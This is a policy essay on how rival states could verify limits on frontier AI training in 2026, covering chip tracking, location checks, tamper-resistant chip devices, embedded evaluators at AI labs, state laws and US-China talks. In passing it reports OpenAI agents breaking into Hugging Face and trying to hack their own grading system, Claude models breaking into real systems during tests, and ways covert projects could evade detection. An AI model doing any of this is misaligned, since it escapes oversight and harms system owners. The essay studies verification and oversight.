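Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is 5% of the total, but a million H100s could complete about 30 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations each in 90 days. A government can use chip records to work out the most a rival could be hiding, but that amount is currently too large to be reassuring.

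Customs records can provide further evidence, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' documents in the same way. Both methods work less well against a country that makes its own equipment. Chinese chips installed in China don't appear in any other country's export records, and Cottier and Bye use an estimate that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million units of its two main AI chips by the end of March 2026.

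Smugglers falsify the records this kind of tracking depends on. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, a figure assumed only to show the scale, that sum would buy about 62,000 chips, nearly twice the number needed to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The charges are accusations, and they don't measure the whole trade because prosecutors can only count the shipments they discover.

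Investigators often depend on people to tell them what they can't find out themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) notes that building and running a data centre involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and equipment sellers, any of whom might reveal it. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

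Scher and colleagues are optimistic about informants. They argue that states would probably accept a strict AI treaty only if many people were already worried about AI, and that some of those people would then report violations. This argument is more convincing for a company in an open society than for a military project whose staff risk prison for informing. Small sites also have fewer employees who could report a violation.

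Intelligence agencies would look for people working on secret AI projects without waiting for them to come forward. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect agencies to watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their habits, companies that look like fronts, and factories that could be converted into data centres. They cite Operation Outside the Box, Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria, as a case where intelligence had exposed a secret nuclear site. A government may be unable to show such evidence without exposing its source, which makes the evidence hard to use in a dispute over compliance.

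Several weak methods can together give a good chance of discovery. Suppose satellites have a 50% chance of revealing a hidden site, chip records 40% and informants 30%. If each method failed independently, the chance that all three would miss the site would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.21, and the chance of discovery would be 79%. In the earlier example of the cheat that waits, a chance of about 53% was enough to make it reveal itself at the first step. The true figure would be lower than 79% because the failures would not be independent, since a state that is careful to hide a building will also be careful about its purchases and staff.

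### When strong models need smaller sites

All of this works better when dangerous training needs a lot of chips, so it is bad news that training most of 2026's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training. Kaplan disclosed this in December 2026, and many of the models used "considerably less", as quoted in backslashN.

A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs 32,000 H100s, well above the size at which satellites can reliably find a site. A run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations needs about 9,600 over the same period, which is right at that limit. Over 180 days, the same run needs only 4,800, and the site could pass for an ordinary commercial building. One reply to backslashN concluded that covert projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so an agreed pause could not last as long.

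Having 5,000 chips would not be enough by itself to build a frontier model. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家, and a covert team would have to steal or rediscover Anthropic's methods. The team would also need computing power for experiments, and more to deploy the finished model widely. A small hidden site is therefore more worrying as a place to repeat a known method than to invent a new one.

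Aarne and Petrie are also reassured that more efficient methods help those with the most chips, who should stay ahead and could use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. On this view, an agreement only has to cover the most advanced capabilities at any given time, and can let older ones spread. That is reasonable if defence keeps pace, but it does not help if a certain level of capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, however far ahead the leaders are.

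How much the disclosure matters therefore depends on where the two rivals set their limit on training runs. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid runs above 10²⁷ operations. A run that size would take more than 300,000 H100s for 90 days. Scher and colleagues would forbid runs above 10²⁴ operations, which a container of 100 H100s could exceed in about 290 days, and would monitor clusters of about 16 H100s or more. Satellites are a serious check on compliance with the 10²⁷ limit but are almost useless for enforcing the 10²⁴ limit.

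Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: making sure monitored sites follow the rules, keeping new chips from being diverted, and finding hidden capacity. As the limit falls, the first two become more expensive but remain possible, while finding hidden capacity becomes impractical. If the two rivals knew where every new chip went, they would have to search only for existing chips.

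### Location checks as a condition of sale

The government of a country that sells AI chips can make the sale conditional on showing where the chips are afterwards. The simplest technical way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a trusted server in a known place. The chip signs the reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 12 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,400 km and the chip is within 1,200 km of the server.

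Suppose the server is in Singapore and a company in Malaysia has bought the chips. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, and a reply that takes only 12 rules out the mainland. A slow reply proves much less, because busy networks and indirect cable routes can make a chip in Malaysia seem as far away as China, though nothing can make a signal travel faster than light. Using several servers narrows the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

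The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, says location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal's round trip over that distance takes about a third of a millisecond, so even a tiny delay in the equipment affects the result. With an error of 20 miles, an exporter can usually still tell which country a chip is in, but a verifier could be unable to confirm that it is in the data centre the rival declared.

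Scher and Thiergart say the main security problem is protecting the secret key. Anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location, for example by putting the key in a device close to the server. A smuggler could also keep the chip off the internet. The seller would then know that the chip had stopped responding but not where it was.

The US Congress has been considering a law of this kind, the Chip Security Act, since May 2025. It would not necessarily require the timing check. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists regular audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, timing checks through a "landmark" server, and any other method the Commerce Department approves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement.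 Rehman, a blogger, pointed out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the "periodic" audits in that version need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest buyer would have time to prepare for them.

By 5 December 2026 the bill was not law. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), published by Senator Banks's office in July, predicted that the Senate's version would include it. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Rehman expected the final text before the end of the month.

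The chip industry has disagreed about whether the checks are possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a member of Congress sponsoring the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

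Nvidia's behaviour has since made the first claim harder to believe. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 30 November Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI chips, would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software collects data from the servers and measures signal delays, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) added that Nvidia would send inspectors to some sites.

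This trial is useful but small. A hundred thousand chips are about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted. Nvidia also gave no date for the new requirement. The results go to Nvidia, which sold the chips, and another government would have to trust Nvidia's account of them. A rival therefore could not yet rely on the tool to check American companies or buyers in third countries.

Supporters of the bill expect it to increase trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for it, argues that the US government could approve more exports if it knew that buyers were not passing the chips on. But buyers might not accept the condition. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions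 in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

Some American critics share part of this concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that a location function could give attackers a new way into systems that use the chips, including those of American allies. A timing check needs very little information from the chip, so the function itself could be nearly harmless, but a buyer would find it hard to be sure that the seller had added nothing else.

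### Turning a seller's control into a shared check

Aarne and Petrie describe a type of device that both rivals might trust, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It is a kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, which is a function built into or attached to AI chips that reports or limits their use. A flexHEG has a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, and a tamper-resistant enclosure protects both. The processor can confirm facts about what the chip has done or block uses that an agreement forbids, and its owners can update the rules if the agreement changes.

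Under the declaration rule, the device might confirm that a chip was not used in an undeclared run, without revealing what it was used for. A location function that the seller controls lets the seller check the buyer, but not the reverse. If both rivals fitted flexHEGs to the chips in their own data centres, each could check the other.

The two rivals would first have to agree on a design, and they have some reason to be suspicious. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. The rivals could examine an existing design together, or develop a new one and make each engineer justify every choice. If they trusted each other too little for that, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification and install the two side by side. The device would lock itself whenever the processors'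 outputs differed, so neither side could secretly use a backdoor in its own processor. Each could also add its own enclosure, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such duplication might raise the cost of the security from, say, 5% to 10%.

In another arrangement, each side would build the enclosures for the other's chips, so both would have a good reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie advise against doing the same with the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw could let one side restrict the other's chips.

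A trustworthy design is of little use if someone can alter the devices in the factory. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that inspectors take a random sample, such as one device in a thousand, and examine it in detail. If someone has tampered with n devices, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is about 10% if 100 chips have been altered, 63% if 1,000 have and more than 99% if 5,000 have. If the examination can recognise tampering, nobody could secretly alter enough chips for a large training run. But copying a finished model out of a data centre might take only one altered chip, which a sample of this size would almost certainly miss.

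Older chips are also a problem because they lack such a device. Aarne and Petrie suggest a census of existing chips, then a recall to add the device to some of them. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Judging by the range of estimates the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected, many experts would consider that optimistic.

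A buyer could refuse the device even if it worked perfectly. Some designs require a chip to renew its operating licence regularly, so whoever issues the licences can switch the chip off by withholding them. This is useful against smuggled chips, but it would also give the seller great power over the buyer's economy in a crisis. The buyer would have even less reason to agree if the seller exempted its own data centres, or just the military ones.

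China also has an alternative in Huawei's chips, which American export conditions cannot cover, but for now it is a poor one. Huawei's campus at Horinger is among the largest in China, yet Cottier and Bye estimate that it has only about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. China gains more by accepting a seller's conditions while its own chips are worse, so American influence over those conditions will probably shrink as Huawei catches up. A government that wants to turn export controls into a shared check therefore has reason to make the offer early and to put the same devices on its own chips.

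## Opening one's own laboratories first

Satellites and chip records cannot show what a rival uses its chips for, and devices that both sides would trust to report it may be years away. A company or government that wants to be believed sooner can invite outsiders into its laboratories to look. In the autumn of 2026, two American AI companies did so before any law required it, Anthropic first and OpenAI a month later.

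### From a promise to an open door

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, said the company would expect to slow or pause if others verifiably did the same. This statement required almost nothing of Anthropic, because nobody could yet verify what the others were doing. The plan its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September began instead with a step Anthropic could take alone.

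Amodei wanted every frontier company to give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished models. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. This would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not insist on this order. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever other companies did, and called on governments to make its competitors do the same.

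Amodei gave two reasons for the change. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

The Hugging Face incident also strengthened the case for giving outside evaluators access early in a model's development. Until recently, they often tested only the final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Companies use their models internally long before releasing them, and much of the risk depends on procedures, such as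 whether monitoring covers every use.

Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI on the same day as Amodei's essay. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the companies did pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

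On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named two more evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

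### What the evaluators may see and publish

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish findings. The other arrangements are closer to outside checks:

| Evaluator and host | Size or length | What the evaluator can examine | What the company can hold back or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, continuing | Internal tools and information, with employee-like access | Narrow redactions, but no veto |
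| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved employees | Confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion; OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and its monitoring | Confidential information; OpenAI can ask for a delay |
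| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, with the reasoning they write out; selected alignment tests | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Anthropic's arrangement stands out because the company has no veto. Boero (2026) reported that METR can publish its conclusions even if Anthropic objects (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, on the French technology site Clubic).

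OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes them. If an engineer tells Apollo's staff about a problem that appears in no document, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot.

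Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish anything about that model. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the company's management will read them. But unreleased models matter most to a rival state, because a developer hiding a breakthrough would not release the model.

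*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for assessors on 22 September include time to fix problems before findings are published. That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but when assessors are checking whether a developer has broken a rule, the delay gives the developer time to remove the evidence.

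Critics thought OpenAI fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved.

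### Whether OpenAI was reciprocating

Mowshowitz describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's, and the best evidence for this is how quickly Altman made it. Five days later, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Elon Musk of SpaceX had also reacted favourably to Amodei's plan.

But OpenAI had reasons of its own. Its agents had caused the Hugging Face incident, and NPR describes Altman's promise as coming amid the alarm that followed. OpenAI had also undergone outside assessment before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, months before Amodei's essay. When OpenAI announced its four agreements, it presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise, which Mowshowitz took as a sign of retreat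 from it.

Anthropic's example probably explains the content and timing of Altman's promise. What OpenAI eventually delivered was much narrower, and the incident and the accord may explain more of it than Anthropic's example does. Osgood would still have counted it as a success, because a side using GRIT invites its rival to respond in any form. That autumn, OpenAI even published its loss curves first, and Anthropic followed.

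Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes another way one company's practices spread. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits do, other companies "become much more interested". Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

Almost none of this would carry over to two rival states. Anthropic and OpenAI recruit from the same pool of researchers, can use the same evaluators, and answer to a government that can bring them together to negotiate. The United States and China have no government above them, and few engineers choose between an American laboratory and a Chinese military one. The episode shows that a first step can spread quickly among competitors who already share institutions, but it gives much less reason to expect China to reciprocate.

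Anthropic's motives were mixed too. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has less to fear from rules that slow everyone. Opening its laboratories would have been more convincing from a company that was behind and had more to lose, although Anthropic did give outsiders access to secrets that a less confident company would have guarded.

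### What outsiders established at Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports three times in 2026, with different levels of access, so comparing the results shows roughly how useful each level is to a reviewer.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR had seen some non-public material. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

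The October review concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It appeared five days after the announcement of employee-like access but was done without that access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

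Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

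Reading the unredacted report was therefore enough to lower METR's opinion of the safeguards. But the reviewers could not look for examples that Anthropic had also left out of the internal report, so they could judge whether the argument followed from the evidence but not whether the evidence was complete.

METR had much deeper access for the work it published on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A pacing agreement would need this kind of finding, about whether a developer has reached a threshold that should trigger action.

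Readers, however, cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions and say which kinds of evidence were missing. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

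Anthropic's stated reason for removing the confidential details was that they might help competing developers move faster. A Chinese government deciding whether to trust an American laboratory is just the kind of reader Anthropic was keeping those details from. Deeper access had taught METR more, but it gave a rival government little more evidence to judge by. To benefit from that access, the rival would have to trust METR or send someone of its own.

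Preparing records for outside evaluators can also lead a company to find problems it had missed, before the evaluators start work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that this search, though made in good faith, had missed. The set contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious.

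METR's independence is open to question. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) pointed out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to refuse the audit. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it free access to their models.

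Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, is harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. The terms announced a month after Gyges wrote give Anthropic no veto over publication, which makes it harder to suppress a bad report, but they don't oblige it to invite another evaluation. If METR left, outsiders would at least notice, and a rival could treat the departure as a warning.

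### What national laws add

A law can require a company to disclose information, and to keep disclosing it after the company has changed its mind. Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, and each law makes it possible to check somewhat more than the one before.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Developers must also register, so outsiders should at least know which companies the state regards as large.

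Anyone, including a foreign analyst, can read a published framework and look for conduct that contradicts it. But incident reports go to American officials. If a foreign government hears of no incidents in a year, it cannot tell whether none happened or nobody reported them, although whistleblower protections make it a little riskier for a company to leave an incident unreported.

Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. An auditor with legal backing would not need the company's invitation to inspect it, which partly answers Gyges. A foreign government would still want to know who chose the auditor, what the audit covered and how much of the result it would be allowed to read.

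The federal government has taken a different approach. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies give officials access to their top models up to 30 days before release. This lets the government check what a model can do, but the 30-day window doesn't apply if a company keeps its best model for internal use and never releases it. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). A rival state can hardly rely on these tests, because it cannot read the rules and the government it is trying to check runs them.

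The framework is less voluntary than its name suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Beijing could at least conclude that Washington can stop an American company quickly when it wants to.

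State laws cannot open the federal government's own AI projects to inspection, including the military projects that would be among a rival's first concerns. For now, a foreign government can compare documents obtained through American law with its own satellite and chip data, but those documents cannot replace verification.

China and the European Union have built their first layers of monitoring differently. Chinese companies must register public-facing generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Foreigners can see the list of registered services, but the review largely covers what a chatbot may say, and it excludes models that a company uses only internally. The EU's AI Act comes closer to international verification, because the European Commission can demand documents from American and Chinese companies that sell powerful models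 in Europe and can evaluate those models itself. Military systems are exempt, so the Commission can check foreign companies but not foreign states.

Amodei now wants federal legislation to include embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits, limits on AI improving itself and a mechanism for pacing. Anthropic's position on state law has been less steady. A draft Anthropic bill that leaked in October would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing". By the end of November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted this argument with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

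### The case for slowing down at home first

Opening laboratories and passing disclosure laws do not slow anyone down. On 5 August, a week after the employees' letter, a research group called the AI Futures Project proposed that the United States also consider pacing its own companies before there is an international agreement. The group's earlier scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", put international coordination first, but in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought that in reality it might be better to start at home and then expand.

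One proposal gives the government four options, roughly from the easiest to the hardest. The government could order a temporary pause in improving frontier models, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. It could instead let training continue within a budget, with at least 70% of compute serving customers and 25% going to safety work that the company publishes. It could also let companies automate their research only with AI models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. The most ambitious option is to cap risk, such as at less than 1% existential risk per month for each company, as estimated by independent assessors.

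The budget of 70% and 25% leaves 5% for unpublished work on capabilities. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could use 50,000 of them for this work. That is enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model in California's SB 53, in about 58 days. The budget would cut the number of experiments a company could run, but it would not by itself stop the company from training a frontier model. Lifland and colleagues seem to expect problems like this, since they want the government to measure capabilities and adjust the percentages.

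The risk ceiling in their example is also looser than it sounds, because a company that ran a 1% risk every month would accumulate a risk of about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²). Assessors who disagreed by a factor of two would disagree about whether the company could operate at all. Lifland and colleagues consider a ceiling the best regime in principle, but concede that its subjectivity makes it vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

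A domestic scheme could prepare for an international one by creating auditors, measurement methods and records before any treaty existed. Some of its products would be useful to a foreign government straight away, because anyone could read the code and results from the quarter of the compute whose work is published. The temporary pause would be harder to confirm from abroad, since satellite images cannot show whether computers are training models or serving customers.

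One objection is that China would use the time to catch up. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September, as quoted by the Center for American Progress: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers would have worse American models and methods to steal, and weaker models to distil, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. *America First*, another essay prompted by the letter, likewise argues that the need for global coordination rests on a doubtful assumption, that China could otherwise overtake the United States.

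How far this reply works depends on how much of China's progress comes from the American frontier. As an illustration, suppose that both countries have been advancing at the same speed, with the United States L months ahead. The United States then slows to a fraction u of its old speed. If a share p of Chinese progress depends on American progress and slows with it, China catches up after

L ÷ [(1 − u)(1 − p)] months

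With a 12-month lead and American progress at half speed, China would catch up in 24 months if none of its progress depended on American work. It would take 48 months if half of its progress did, and it would never catch up if all of it did. With a six-month lead, the first two times would be 12 and 24 months. Nobody knows the actual share, and it would probably fall during a long slowdown, as Chinese companies ran out of American advances to copy and did more research of their own. The reply from Lifland and colleagues is therefore strong for a slowdown lasting months and weaker for one lasting several years.

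Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives some support to a high value of p. It describes a Chinese strategy of accepting a lag in models while winning on applications such as robots and drones. It says smuggled chips and stolen technology keep the lag to one or two years instead of four or five. If so, stopping the smuggling and theft would give the United States more time than a moderate slowdown would take.

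Amodei's answer to the objection draws on the same idea. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and it has other ways to hold China back, including three bills on chips, one of them the Chip Security Act. These measures would protect the American lead during a slowdown, but they would also make the slowdown less reassuring to China. Beijing would see its rival easing off while trying to stop China from catching up, and might reasonably conclude that Washington had found an easier way to stay ahead. To persuade China to reciprocate, the United States would have to offer something valuable that China could check.

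## First steps between the United States and China

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other when something went wrong. According to the United States, they had also agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions. None of these commitments is a treaty, and neither government has described how the other could check that they are being kept.

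### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next US president. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, this was mainly because general diplomats and security officials ran the talks without institutions that understood or had authority over frontier models.

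Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. China presented a new government dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no similar statement at the time. 新京报's *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026) reported that in July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said China was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI.

By September the United States had its own proposal. Officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side suggested an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

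The visit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and an agreement to set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026).

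The two governments gave similar accounts of the substance. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that both announced the channel and more talks in November. China's foreign ministry added that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. American officials stressed the limits. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

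It is unclear whether the incident channel works yet. 央视新闻's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme by China's state broadcaster, quoted Kevin Rudd, the president of the Asia Society, as saying he understood it was already running. But on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Bessent still described it only as something the two sides had agreed to establish. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The White House announcement had not defined what counts as an incident either.

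Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue does not commit either country to slowing AI development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the accounts differed more. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, does not mention military decisions (杨 and 王, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 2026). It says Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump wanted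 more cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence. It reports no separate session of the AI dialogue.

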